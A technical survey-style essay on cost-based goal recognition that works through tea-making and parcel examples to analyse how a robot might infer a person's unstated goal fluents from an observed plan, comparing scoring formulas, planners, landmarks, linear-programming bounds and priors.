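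When the costs are exact, the difference inside the vertical bars is therefore never negative, and the absolute value has no effect. A negative difference would mean there was an error, such as the planner returning a plan for tea from good leaves that costs 8 when the observed plan achieves the same goal for 6. The formula would then treat the two extra units as unexplained effort and lower the score of good leaves to e^−2, about 0.14. It would be better to replace the 8 with 6, since the observed plan shows that 6 is enough.

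The inequalities also cap the score at 1 and keep it from falling below exp(−β × gap), the score of the stated goal alone. In the tea task, the range is 0.05 to 1. If the person supplies an optimal plan for the stated goal, the gap is zero and the lower limit is also 1, so every fluent scores 1.

Ties are common when every action costs 1, as Mechergui and Sreedharan assume. The cost left over is then a whole number between zero and the gap, so a gap of 3 allows only four different scores. In their benchmark problems, between 3 and 69 unstated fluents are true when the plan ends. With 69 candidates, some must tie unless the gap is at least 68.

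The scores, unlike their order, depend on the unit of cost. With β = 1, each unit left over divides the score by e, about 2.72. If the observer measured the same plans in minutes and each step took ten minutes, the ladder at the cupboard would have ten units left over and score about 0.00005. An observer who changes the unit must therefore also change β to keep the scores the same, here from 1 to 0.1.

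### Where the formula comes from

Mechergui and Sreedharan say that they follow the conventions of Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 paper, but they don't derive the formula. It can be derived from the Boltzmann assumption with one approximation. For a person with goal G, the probability of choosing plan π is

P(π | G) = exp(−βC(π)) / Σ exp(−βC(π′)),

where the sum runs over the plans π′ for G that the person might choose. Keeping only the largest term in the sum, which belongs to a cheapest plan and equals exp(−βc(G)), gives

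exp(−β(C(π) − c(G))).

Replacing G with G^H ∪ {f} gives the fluent score, which measures how probable the observed plan is relative to a lowest-cost plan for the same goal. A score of 1 means that someone with that goal would be at least as likely to choose the observed plan as any other single plan, though they might still choose a different one.

The approximation avoids computing the full sum, which can be infinite if plans may have any length. In the tea task, someone who has already made tea could go on fetching the ladder, taking poor leaves or boiling water, in any order, indefinitely. With β = 1, each added step triples the number of these plans but divides the weight of each by only 2.72, so their total weight is infinite. An observer who wanted the exact probability would have to restrict the plans or use a larger β.

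The approximation also discards information that would help to distinguish the goal of good leaves from the goal of climbing the ladder. Suppose the person considers only the cheapest plans for their goal, and plans that use the same actions in a different order count as one. Tea from good leaves has one such plan, so its probability is 1. Tea with the ladder climbed has two, since the robot could come back down and use the poor leaves, so the observed plan has a probability of 1/2. If the two goals were equally probable beforehand, good leaves would now be twice as probable as climbing the ladder. The formula gives both goals a score of 1 because it compares the observed plan with one cheapest plan and ignores how many others there are.

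The result of this derivation is also a likelihood, the probability of the plan given the goal, while the left side of Mechergui and Sreedharan's formula is the probability of a fluent given the plan. Converting one to the other requires a prior. Ramírez and Geffner include a separate prior factor for each goal. The fluent formula has no such factor, so using it implicitly assumes that a wish to have the ladder climbed is at least as likely beforehand as a wish for good tea.

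### Comparison with the 2010 cost difference

The fluent score subtracts the ordinary optimal cost, whereas the 2010 score subtracts the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't contain the observations. For most candidates this makes no difference.

Let G be the stated goal with one fluent added. If the observer has seen the whole plan and the plan is suboptimal for G, both methods give C(π) − c(G), as they do for the stated goal alone. In the tea task, both give 1 when the added fluent is the ladder at the cupboard and 3 when it is boiled water.

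The two differences can disagree only when the observed plan is optimal for G, in which case the fluent score's difference is zero. If every action has a positive cost, adding a step to the observed plan raises its cost, so the observed plan is the only optimal plan that contains the observations. The 2010 difference is then also zero if G has another optimal plan, and negative if it doesn't. With all six actions observed, the 2010 difference is zero for both climbing the ladder and good leaves, because the water could boil at a different time, so the two tie again.

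In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, an extended version of their earlier work, Masters and Sardina (2019) state that the equivalence holds for planning with actions as well as for paths. The simpler difference gave the same results as the 2010 formula in less than half the time, except in the one case where the two disagree. For hidden goals, the planner therefore runs once for each candidate fluent instead of twice.

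Masters and Sardina also show that the disagreement often leaves the ranking unchanged. If the observations are unavoidable in every optimal plan for one goal and suboptimal for all the others, both differences rank the goals in the same order. The order can change if the observations fit optimal plans for several goals and are unavoidable for at least one of them. They suggest that one would arguably expect such goals to tie.

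A tie is less satisfactory when one fluent is the end and the other is its means. Suppose the observer ignores the boiling and brewing and uses only the four steps from fetching the ladder to taking the good leaves. Every plan for tea from good leaves contains these four steps in order, so the 2010 likelihood for good leaves is 1. Someone who wants the ladder climbed can use the poor leaves at no extra cost, so the likelihood for the ladder is 1/2. The 2010 score therefore puts good leaves ahead by two to one, the same ratio as counting the lowest-cost plans. Subtracting the ordinary optimal cost gives zero for both and restores the tie, so the simpler calculation can't separate the two in the very case Mechergui and Sreedharan use as their example.

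The same difference Δ gives different values for the fluent score and the 2010 likelihood. In the 2010 model, exp(−βΔ) is the odds of the observations under a given goal, which Ramírez and Geffner convert into a likelihood. Differences of 0, 1 and 3 give fluent scores of 1, 0.37 and 0.05 but likelihoods of 0.50, 0.27 and 0.047. Both always give the same order, but good leaves lead boiled water by a factor of 20 under the fluent score and about 10.5 under the 2010 likelihood.

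### The missing constant

A formula with ∝ in it gives a probability only when combined with a constant of proportionality. Mechergui and Sreedharan don't give one in the conference paper or in their two-page 2023 summary. Mechergui's 2024 master's thesis, supervised by Sreedharan, repeats the formula and its explanation without adding the constant. Several readings of the formula are possible, and they give very different numbers.

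| Fluent | Raw score | Rank | Share of the total | Separate probability, prior 0.5 | Separate probability, prior 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good leaves used | 1 | joint first | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Ladder climbed | 1 | joint first | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Ladder at cupboard | 0.37 | third | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Water boiled | 0.05 | fourth | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Reading the scores as a ranking requires the fewest assumptions. The constant doesn't affect the order, and neither does β as long as it is positive. But a ranking always has a top candidate, even if the person wants nothing beyond the stated goal, so the observer can't decide from the ranking whether to act on that candidate.

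Dividing each score by the total, here about 2.42, turns the scores into a probability distribution over fluents. Ramírez and Geffner treat goals this way, which works because the person has exactly one of the goals on the list. But a person can want several unstated fluents at once, and a distribution over fluents assumes exactly one. Good leaves and a climbed ladder could not both have a probability above one half, however strong the evidence for both. Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition of the problem allows any number of missing goal fluents, although exactly one was missing in their experiments because they created each stated goal by deleting one at random.

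The shares also depend on how finely the model describes the world. Suppose the person's model has another fluent, "ladder used", which becomes true whenever the robot climbs. It would also score 1, and the share of good leaves would fall from 0.41 to 0.29, although neither the plan nor the person's wishes have changed.

Mechergui and Sreedharan use the numbers in ways that require a separate yes-or-no probability for each fluent. To decide which fluent to ask about, they weight the value of a "yes" by p and the value of a "no" by 1 − p. They also multiply the probabilities of several fluents to estimate the chance that the person wants all of them, which would make no sense if the person could want only one. Tulli and colleagues, including Sreedharan, likewise give each candidate one probability of being wanted and another of not being wanted. They find candidates among the states that every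 route to the goal passes through and don't use cost gaps, so their method doesn't supply the constant either.

The raw scores can't serve as these probabilities. Setting the constant to 1 would make the observer certain that the person wants the ladder climbed, leaving nothing to ask about. The result is worse when the person supplies an optimal plan for exactly what they stated. Every fluent true at the end would then have a probability of 1, so the observer would be certain that the person wanted all of them, even though the plan shows no sign of a hidden goal.

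Bayes' rule offers a way to get separate probabilities. For each fluent, the observer compares two hypotheses: the person wants the stated goal and f, or the person wants only the stated goal. Let q be the prior probability of the first. Dividing the two approximate likelihoods cancels the cost of the observed plan, and the odds that the person wants f become

p / (1 − p) = (q / (1 − q)) × exp(βE(f)).

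With equal priors, this makes the odds for f proportional to its score, whereas the published formula makes the probability proportional to the score. The last two columns of the table use this calculation, again with β = 1. A fluent that explains no cost keeps its prior, so boiled water stays at 0.50 or 0.20. This is more sensible than 0.05, because the ladder is not evidence of whether the person wants water in the tea.

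The drawback is that the observer has to choose a prior, and that choice moves the probability that the person wants the ladder at the cupboard from 0.88 to 0.65. Both figures seem high for something the person probably doesn't care about. They are high because the calculation compares a wish for the ladder at the cupboard with no extra wish. If the observer already assumed that the person wanted good leaves, the ladder would have to be at the cupboard anyway, so adding it to the goal would not raise the plan's cost, and its probability would return to the prior.

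## Getting the costs from a planner, exactly or approximately

Every version of the fluent score needs optimal costs, and computing each cost takes one run of a planner. With n candidate fluents, the observer needs n + 1 runs: one for the stated goal alone and one for each fluent added to it. The 2010 method needs two runs for each of those goals. Comparing every possible set of fluents takes up to 2^n runs. On Mechergui and Sreedharan's largest problem, which has 69 candidates, the fluent score takes 70 runs, the 2010 method takes 140, and comparing all the sets takes up to about 5.9 × 10^20.

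Published timings give an idea of how long a run takes. E-Martín, R-Moreno and Smith, in *A Fast Goal Recognition Technique based on Interaction Estimates*, applied the 2010 method to a block-stacking benchmark with about 20 candidate words. With every action observed, an optimal planner took 705 seconds per problem, or about 17 seconds for each plan cost it computed. At that rate, 70 runs take 20 minutes, and 2^69 runs take more than 300 trillion years.

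The observer can skip some of the 70 runs. The lowest-cost plan for plain tea also boils the water, so adding "water boiled" to the goal can't raise the cost, and the observer can skip the run for that fluent. The same is true of any fluent that holds at the end of the lowest-cost plan for the stated goal. For the others, the planner only has to look for plans that cost less than the observed one. If there are none, the observed plan is optimal for the enlarged goal and the fluent scores 1.

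### When the planner's costs are too high

An optimal planner is slow largely because it has to rule out every cheaper plan. Planners that don't guarantee optimality are often faster, but the plan they return may cost more than c(G^H ∪ {f}), though never less. As long as the returned cost stays below the cost of the observed plan, any overestimate makes the fluent seem to explain more than it does.

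Suppose a planner searches for a way to make tea and have the water boiled, but returns a plan that also fetches and places the ladder unnecessarily. The plan costs 5 instead of 3. The boiled-water goal now leaves one unit of cost unexplained instead of three, so its score rises from 0.05 to 0.37, the same as the score for the goal of having the ladder at the cupboard.

Capping the planner's cost at the observed plan's cost, as in the earlier example of good leaves, only shows that the true cost is at most 6. If the planner returned 8 for boiled water, the cap would give a score of 1 to a fluent that explains nothing, while the uncapped formula would give it 0.14.

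The observer can get a tighter cap from the other plans it has computed. Each of them achieves the stated goal, and simulating it shows which candidate fluents it also makes true. The observer can then cap each fluent's cost at the lowest cost among all the plans that achieve it, including the observed plan. For example, the three-step plan for plain tea lowers the cap for boiled water to 3. This takes no further search, but a fluent still gets too much credit if every plan found for it is wasteful.

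An error in the cost of the stated goal does not affect the ranking, but it does affect probabilities that use the explained cost. If the planner returned 5 for plain tea, good leaves would seem to explain one unit of cost instead of three. With β = 1 and equal priors, the odds in favour of good leaves would then fall from about 20 to 2.7.

E-Martín and colleagues' experiments show how much the choice of planner can matter. The experiments used six benchmark domains from Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 tests, with 15 problems in each. The table covers the case closest to a hidden goal, where the recogniser sees every action. Each cell gives the average time in seconds and the fraction of problems in which the true goal was among the goals rated most probable. LAMA stopped at its first plan. The last column gives results for E-Martín and colleagues' own method, which runs no planner.

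| Domain | Optimal planner | LAMA, first plan | Interaction estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block words | 705 s / 1 | 849 s / 0.93 | 1.0 s / 1 |
| Campus | 1.8 s / 1 | 0.7 s / 1 | 0.3 s / 1 |
| Easy grid | 225 s / 1 | 10 s / 0.26 | 108 s / 1 |
| Intrusion detection | 588 s / 1 | 3.3 s / 0 | 0.9 s / 1 |
| Kitchen | 694 s / 1 | 0.4 s / 0.73 | 0.3 s / 1 |
| Logistics | 46 s / 1 | 5.5 s / 1 | 0.9 s / 1 |

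The grid result is the clearest warning. With LAMA's first plans, the recogniser put the true goal among the leaders in only 4 of 15 problems, although it had observed the whole plan and named 1.66 leading goals on average. The zero for intrusion detection is harder to interpret because the average number of leading goals there was also zero, which suggests that the program produced no ranking at all. The fluent score should be less fragile than these figures suggest, because the observer adds up the cost of the observed plan directly and needs the planner only for the other term.

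### Using only the start and the latest position

For movement on a map, Masters and Sardina go beyond replacing the cost of a non-complying plan with the ordinary optimal cost. They drop the path as well and score each destination by

D(G) = c(x, G) − c(s, G),

where s is the starting point, x is the latest observed position, and c(x, G) is the optimal cost of getting from x to G. A smaller value makes G more probable. The path from s to x costs the same whichever destination the person has in mind, so it cancels when the observer compares two destinations. The ranking is therefore the same as with the whole path.

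If the possible starting points and destinations are known, the observer can compute the ranking for every position before anyone moves. With equal priors, the observer can also compute a radius around each destination within which that destination must rank first. For each rival, the observer adds the distance between the two destinations to the distance from the start to the destination itself, subtracts the distance from the start to the rival, and halves the result. The radius is the smallest of these values. In one of Masters and Sardina's examples, destinations R and L are 8 and 11 units from the start and 9 units apart. The radius is (9 + 8 − 11) / 2 = 3 around R and (9 + 11 − 8) / 2 = 6 around L.

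Tests of the formula used 774 problems from game maps and room layouts. In the rooms, with the first 20% of an optimal path observed, computing the 2010 difference took 94.5 seconds per problem, the simpler difference took 7.2, and using the latest position alone took 3.4. The most probable destination was always the same, but the probabilities usually differed, matching the 2010 values in at most 17% of problems in any row of the results. Dropping the path subtracts the same amount from every destination's difference. Under a plain exponential, this would only rescale the likelihoods, but under the 2010 formula it changes their ratios. The results were also sensitive to β. In the rooms, where routes averaged 372 units, β = 1 pushed the probabilities to almost 0 or 1, so the tests used β = 0.1.

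Wasteful paths don't disturb the ranking, but only because the formula ignores them. Someone who zigzags between several airport gates gets the same ranking as someone who walks straight to the same spot, a limitation that the 2010 score shares. (Masters and Sardina take up irrational behaviour in separate work.)

In problems other than navigating a map, the latest observation rarely includes everything that matters. In another of their examples, a person loads a gun and later arrives at an airport. The arrival alone fits both a holiday and a plan to shoot the ambassador, and only the earlier loading of the gun distinguishes the two.

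An observer with a complete plan doesn't have this problem, because simulating the plan gives the full final state. But every candidate fluent is already true in that state, so c(x, G) is zero for all of them and D becomes −c(s, G^H ∪ {f}). This is the fluent ranking again, from the same planner runs, so the formula saves work only when the person is still partway through the plan.

### Dividing instead of subtracting

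A detour of three steps means more on a short route than on a long one, but a difference in cost treats them alike. Vered, Kaminka and Biham, in *Online Goal Recognition through Mirroring*, use a ratio instead:

R(G) = c(G) / (cost so far + cost from here to G).

The numerator is the optimal cost from the start, and the denominator is the lowest total cost of reaching the goal after following the observed path. The ratio is 1 for an optimal path and falls as the detour grows. Dividing each goal's ratio by the sum of the ratios for all goals gives probabilities. The planner computes c(G) once for each goal, then runs once per goal whenever a new observation arrives.

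Vered and colleagues compared the ratio with a difference on 12 navigation problems in a three-dimensional environment. Each of the six destinations had two paths, one close to optimal and one with a detour past other destinations. On average, the ratio settled on the right destination earlier, ranked it higher along the way and ranked it first more often. This is a small set of problems from a single environment.

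Vered and colleagues also showed the same paths to 19 people. The recogniser generally handled the detours better than the people did, and for some destinations it did better on the detour than on the efficient path. The researchers infer that people rely very strongly on the assumption that others act efficiently.

Their study also compares the planner-based method with hidden Markov models, which learn the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. They trained these models on 20 near-optimal paths for each of 110 navigation problems. The planner-based method used no training data but did about as well, and it ranked the true destination higher on average. The problems favoured the learned models because the paths to be recognised were similar to those used in training.

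For hidden goals behind a complete plan, the ratio becomes c(G^H ∪ {f}) / C(π). In the tea task it is 1 for good leaves and for climbing the ladder, 0.83 for the ladder at the cupboard and 0.5 for boiled water. The denominator is the same for every fluent, so the ratio always ranks fluents in the same order as the fluent score and loses the advantage it had in the navigation test. It does avoid the problem of units, since minutes and steps give the same values. But when plans are long, a fluent that explains nothing can still score high. If the stated goal cost 50 and the observed plan 53, such a fluent would score 0.94.

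### Estimating the costs without a search

E-Martín and colleagues estimate costs from a plan graph, which lists, level by level, the fluents that could become true and the actions that could become possible. The program passes costs up through the levels. An action's total cost includes the cost of its preconditions, and a fluent's cost is the lowest total cost of any action that adds it.

Adding up the costs of separate fluents can be badly wrong, because one action may serve two of them or get in the way of one. The method therefore keeps a correction for each pair, called the interaction:

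I(p, q) = c({p, q}) − c({p}) − c({q}).

A negative interaction value means that achieving two fluents together costs less than the sum of their separate costs, and an infinite value means that they can't both hold. The estimated cost of a goal is the sum of its fluents' costs plus the interaction values of all their pairs.

In the tea task, making tea costs 3, using the good leaves costs 4, and doing both costs 6. The interaction is −1 because taking the good leaves also supplies the leaves for the tea. Without this correction, the estimate would be 7, which is more than the observed plan costs. Adding boiled water to the tea goal would give 3 + 1 = 4 and seem to explain one unit of the extra cost, but its interaction of −1 brings the total back to 3. These figures use exact interactions, whereas the program has to estimate them from the graph and ignores effects that appear only when three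 or more fluents combine.

With every action observed, the estimates placed the true goal among the top-ranked goals in every problem. This took about a second or less, except in the grid domain. With half of the actions observed, the fraction of problems in which the true goal was among the top-ranked fell to 0.40 in block words, where the optimal planner still scored 1, and to 0.53 in logistics, where it scored 0.66. The observed plans came from LAMA, so they could include wasted steps, but repeating the tests with optimal plans did not change the results.

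The method seems well suited to hidden goals because a single graph supplies estimates for all 69 candidates. An observer who has the complete plan can also skip pruning the graph to fit the observations, a step that can discard the true goal. However, when Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, ran the original code on their own problems, it did worse than in the published tests, and in some domains it gave every goal the same score. They suspected that differences in problem size were the cause and were still working with E-Martín and colleagues to explain the results.

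### Landmarks

Pereira and colleagues avoid costs altogether. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal, as "water boiled" must be for tea. Their first score averages, over the fluents g that make up a goal G, the share of each fluent's landmarks that the person has already reached:

h(G) = (1 / |G|) × Σ (landmarks of g reached / all landmarks of g).

In their example, someone may be stacking blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD, and has lifted E off A and put it on D. The scores are 0.66, 0.54 and 0.58 respectively. A second score weights each landmark by 1 divided by the number of candidate goals that have it, so widely shared landmarks count less. The score is the weight reached divided by the total weight. This gives 0.58, 0.42 and 0.44, a wider lead for RED.

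The program extracts the landmarks once for each goal and never runs a planner. Pereira and colleagues report that their method was faster and more accurate on 15 domains than four earlier approaches, including the 2010 method and the interaction estimates. To allow for wasteful plans and missing observations, the program returns every goal whose score is within a threshold of the highest, such as 10 or 20 percentage points. Accuracy rises with the threshold, partly because a longer list is more likely to contain the true goal.

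This approach fails when the plan is complete and the goal is hidden. Every candidate fluent is true at the end, so the plan has reached all the landmarks of every candidate, and good leaves, the ladder and boiled water all score 1. The fluents differ in how much effort they required, which landmark counts don't measure. Pereira and colleagues prove that the true goal always ranks first or ties for first, but their proof excludes a closely related case, lists in which one goal contains another, as the stated goal plus one fluent contains the stated goal.

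### A lower bound from linear programming

Landmarks can still help to estimate costs. Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, give each action o a variable Y_o for the number of times a plan uses it. The program then minimises

Σ cost(o) × Y_o

subject to constraints that every real plan satisfies. If every plan must include at least one action from a set L, for instance, the Y_o of those actions must add up to at least 1. Another constraint can represent the observed actions. Allowing fractional values turns the task into a linear program, which is faster to solve.

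The solution says how often to use each action but not in what order, and there may be no order that works. Its cost is therefore a lower bound on the optimal cost, and adding constraints can raise the bound but never lower it. The bound can be too low, whereas a non-optimal planner's cost can be too high, so a fluent may get too little credit. For tea from good leaves, constraints that require each of the six actions give the exact cost of 6. Without the constraint that requires fetching the ladder, the program would return 5, and the score of good leaves would drop from 1 to 0.37. Such omissions are likely in practice because the efficient algorithms for finding landmarks generally find only some of them.

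The true cost lies between this bound and the lowest cost among the plans already found. When the two are equal, the cost is known exactly and no optimal search is necessary. Even a range of 5 to 6 for good leaves is enough to place them above boiled water at 3.

Meneguzzi and colleagues report that stronger constraints raised the estimates for wrong goals more than those for right ones, which makes the two easier to tell apart. They also define which goals count as correct answers when the observed plan is wasteful. For each goal, they divide the cost of the cheapest plan that fits the observations by the goal's optimal cost. The goal is in the correct set if this ratio is no higher than the real plan's cost divided by the true goal's optimal cost. When the complete plan is observed, the set includes every candidate whose optimal cost is at least as high as the true goal's. If the person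 wants good leaves, climbing the ladder is also in the set, so the tie between them is not an error by this standard.

### Many plans for each goal

All of these methods except the sampling method in *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited*, by Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea, use at most one cost for each goal. Pereira and colleagues tested the sampling method by requesting 1,000 plans, as in the original experiments. On the Campus problems with half of the actions observed, its answer included the true goal in 6 of 15 cases. They wrote their own version because the original code wasn't available, so this figure may not reflect the original program.

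Instead of running separately for each fluent, a planner could list all plans for the stated goal in order of cost. The first plan that leaves f true has cost c(G^H ∪ {f}), so one list covers every candidate. But the list has to reach plans that cost as much as the observed one, and it includes every reordering and every plan with a useless step. Unless the gap is small, n + 1 ordinary runs are probably less work.

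### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on whether the observer has the complete plan, and then on how much time there is to search.

| Case | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Complete plan, small model | Optimal planner, n + 1 runs | Slow on larger models |
| Complete plan, optimal search too slow | Best plans found in the time available, pooled across fluents, with a linear-programming lower bound | The range may be too wide to rank some fluents |
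| Complete plan, many candidates, little time | Interaction estimates to make a shortlist, then a planner | A wrong estimate can remove the right fluent before the planner runs |
| Partial path on a map | Start and latest position | Fails if anything besides position matters |
| Partial plan, goals at very different distances | Cost ratio | Little contrast between goals on long plans |
| Partial plan, separate goals, very little time | Landmarks | Can't separate a goal from a larger goal that contains it |
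| Unreliable observations | Many plans for each goal | Depends on which plans the planner returns |

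## Several unstated fluents, by-products and goals that cost nothing

Scoring one fluent at a time can rank the wrong fluent first, even when the costs are exact, the observer has the person's own model, and the plan has no wasted steps. This happens easily when the person has left out more than one fluent.

Suppose someone sends a robot on an errand that costs 4 and also wants it to deliver two parcels, A and B, but mentions only the errand. Each parcel takes two actions to collect and one to deliver. Collecting both also completes a log, which the person doesn't care about. The plan includes the deliveries and costs 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so the gap is 6.

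Three unstated fluents are true at the end: "A delivered", "B delivered" and "log complete". The table gives the score for every combination of them, with β = 1.

| Added to the errand | Optimal cost | Cost left over | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | 0.002 |
| One delivery (A or B) | 7 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Log complete | 8 | 2 | 0.14 |
| One delivery and the log | 9 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Both deliveries | 10 | 0 | 1 |
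| Both deliveries and the log | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The log ranks first among the single fluents. It is a by-product, a fluent that the plan makes true although the person doesn't want it for its own sake. Completing the log takes all four collecting actions, whereas a single delivery takes only the three actions spent on one parcel. A means still can't outscore its end, but the end here is the pair of deliveries, which a ranking of single fluents doesn't include. More parcels make the problem worse. With ten, the log explains 20 units of cost, while each delivery still explains 3.

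### The largest set always fits

Scoring sets of fluents gives the two deliveries a score of 1, but the two deliveries plus the log also score 1. As with single fluents, adding more of what the plan achieved either leaves a goal's optimal cost unchanged or raises it toward the plan's cost. The set of everything the plan achieved therefore scores at least as well as any smaller set, whatever the person wants. In the tea task, that set includes "ladder climbed". A robot that adopted the whole set as its goal would conclude that it couldn't serve the person, even if it could reach the good leaves with a long arm.

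The observer can shrink the set by removing any fluent whose removal leaves the optimal cost unchanged. This takes about one planner run per fluent. In the parcel example, the cost stays at 10 when the log is removed but falls when either delivery is removed, so only the two deliveries remain. In the tea task, however, the result depends on the order of removal. The observer removes whichever it tries first, the good leaves or the ladder, and keeps the other. The procedure also removes every wanted fluent that adds no cost.

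Language models that propose a goal directly, without computing costs, also tend to add fluents. Sikes and Sreedharan gave several language models the person's plan and both models of the task, and asked for the person's full goal. The problems came from five planning domains. Each goal had two to six fluents, some of which were missing from the robot's goal. With the better of two prompts, Qwen3.5-27B found between 44% and 75% of these hidden fluents, depending on the domain. That measure is lenient, because an answer that listed everything the plan achieved would find them all. Qwen3.5-27B named exactly the right hidden set in only 15% to 56% of problems. In the block-stacking domain, Mistral-Small-24B added unwanted fluents to 82% of its answers, four on average. All the models tested were open and had at most 70 billion parameters, so stronger systems may do better.

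### Holding back large sets

A prior can make larger sets less probable. A simple one multiplies a set's score by a number q for each added fluent. This amounts to assuming that the person wants each fluent independently of the others, with prior odds of q to 1, so each fluent has a prior probability of about 0.17 if q is 0.2 and about 0.09 if q is 0.1. The table gives each set's share of the total for the parcel example.

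| Added to the errand | Share, q = 0.2 | Share, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| One delivery (each) | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Log complete | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| One delivery and the log (each) | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Both deliveries | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Both deliveries and the log | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With q = 0.2, the two deliveries come first. With q = 0.1, the log does. The two deliveries have a weight of q² × 1 and the log has a weight of q × exp(−2), so the lead changes at

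q = exp(−2) ≈ 0.135.

If q is below exp(−4), about 0.018, even the log ranks below "nothing", and the observer concludes that the person wanted only the errand. The choice between a prior probability of 17% and one of 9% determines the answer, but an observer would need good grounds to prefer 17%.

The switching point also depends on β: it is exp(−2β), which is 0.37 when β is 0.5 and 0.018 when β is 2. An observer who keeps q at 0.2 but lowers β from 1 to 0.5 would therefore select the log. A lower β means that the person cares less about saving effort, so six units of extra effort are weaker evidence and no longer justify adding a second fluent.

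The observer can also add up the shares of all the sets that contain a given fluent to get that fluent's probability. With q = 0.2, this is 0.57 for each delivery and 0.51 for the log. These probabilities are not independent. If the observer learned that the person wanted the log, the probability of each delivery would fall to 0.35, because the log would already account for the collecting, and if the person didn't want the log, the probability of each delivery would rise to 0.80. Mechergui and Sreedharan multiply separate probabilities to get a lower bound on the value of a question, but their proof assumes that the fluents are independent. Two fluents that depend on the same actions violate that assumption, even if the person's wishes for them were independent beforehand.

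### Where a prior can come from

*Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with a woman who stops in the street, turns round and runs back. She may be behaving erratically, have changed her mind, or have just finished an errand that the observer didn't know about. Baker and colleagues argue that inferring goals from actions requires strong prior knowledge of the goals people have. They compare priors that allow a person to change goals with priors that allow a subgoal on the way to a final goal. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2016) uses a nonparametric model of subgoals, which doesn't fix their number in advance.

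Virtually every approach to goal recognition assumes that all goals are equally probable, according to *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2021). This assumption is far from neutral when applied to sets of fluents. If all 2^69 sets in Mechergui and Sreedharan's largest problem were equally probable, each fluent would have a prior probability of one half, and the observer would expect the person to have left about 35 wishes unstated.

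Gusmão and colleagues propose to learn the prior from earlier episodes with the same person. Their program runs a recogniser on each episode without a prior, and counts how often each goal ranks first or ties for first. It uses only the episodes in which the true goal is among the leaders, so someone has to supply the true goals. The prior is then

P(G) = (k + count of G) / (k × number of goals + total count),

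where k, which they set to 1, keeps any goal from having a probability of zero.

The same formula works for a single fluent, with "wanted" and "not wanted" as the two options. If the person wanted good leaves in 8 of 10 earlier requests for tea and never wanted to climb a ladder, the priors are 9/12 and 1/12. Either fluent explains the whole gap, so the choice between them depends on the priors. If the two wishes are independent, wanting only good leaves is 33 times as probable as wanting only to climb the ladder.

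In Gusmão and colleagues' tests, learned priors helped most when the recogniser had few observations. With a tenth of the actions observed in a block-stacking domain, the true goal ranked first, alone or tied, in 21.9% of problems without a prior and 43.9% with a prior learned from someone who pursued a favourite goal half the time. But with the complete plan observed, the learned prior reduced the figure from 100% to 65.6%. Without the prior, an average of 1.5 goals had tied for first, and the prior broke the ties, often in favour of the wrong goal. This may be because the program adds 1 to every goal that ties for first, so a goal that often ties collects counts even when nobody wanted it. By-products would also collect counts if an observer used this method.

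An observer with no history of the person could use how common a goal is among people in general. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) based a prior on word frequencies for a task in which people guess the word somebody is building from lettered blocks. The raw frequencies matched people's guesses poorly. The best match came from flattening them with a "temperature" of 4, which usually means raising each frequency to the power 1/4, so that a word 10,000 times as common as another is only 10 times as probable. General frequencies are likely to be less useful for unstated wishes, because records of what people ask for omit the things they don't mention.

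*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) makes a goal's prior inversely proportional to the cost of its shortest plan, on the grounds that people are more likely to go for things that are close to them. This prior doesn't penalize larger sets when the extra fluents add no cost. The two deliveries cost 10 with or without the log, so both sets get the same prior and remain tied.

None of these priors accounts for wishes that tend to go together. *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (2013) describes a way to do so with a belief network, a diagram of which variables depend on which. The network links the variables for a person's top-level goals and expresses their dependence as conditional probabilities. In the parcel example, suppose each fluent has a prior probability of 1/11 (q = 0.1), but someone who wants one delivery also wants the other with probability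 0.8. The odds are then six to one in favor of the two deliveries over the log, whereas independent priors favor the log. Knowing that people who send one parcel usually send both is more useful here than a more precise value of q.

### Wanted fluents that add no cost

Applying the same penalty to every fluent keeps by-products out of the inferred goal, but it also keeps out boiled water. Boiled water explains none of the ladder plan's cost, so its probability stays at the prior (0.17 with q = 0.2), although the person surely wants it. No single value of q is high enough for the water and low enough for the log, so the prior has to differ from fluent to fluent.

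The same is true of the good leaves if the tea drinker never thought of the poor ones, because the cost gap is then zero. A fluent explains a plan's extra cost only if the person knew a cheaper plan for the stated goal but couldn't use it because they also wanted the fluent.

Costs are also little help when someone chooses between options that cost the same. Suppose that green tea and black tea are next to each other on the low shelf and the plan uses the green. A plan to make green tea costs no more than a plan to make any tea, so the costs give no evidence that "green tea used" was a goal. Counting plans gives a little evidence. A person who doesn't care would take the green tea half the time, and a person who wants it would take it every time, so the choice favours a wish for green tea by two to one. If the person chose green tea ten mornings in a row, the ratio would be 1,024 to one.

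### What the person thinks unavoidable

Tulli and colleagues start with the fluents that a cost gap can't reveal. Their method treats any state the person thinks unavoidable as a possible unstated wish, and assumes that all the unstated wishes are states of this kind. Such a state is called a bottleneck because it lies on every route from the start to the goal in the person's model, as the river crossing and the city centre do in the museum example. The models are Markov decision processes, in which an action can lead to several states with different probabilities.

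To test whether a state is a bottleneck, the program gives the goal a small reward and the state a larger penalty, say 1 and −2, and computes the best value obtainable from the start. This value is positive exactly when some route to the goal avoids the state, because the penalty outweighs the reward on any route that passes through it. Before the test, the program replaces each chance outcome with a separate action that always produces it. The same routes still exist, so the bottlenecks don't change.

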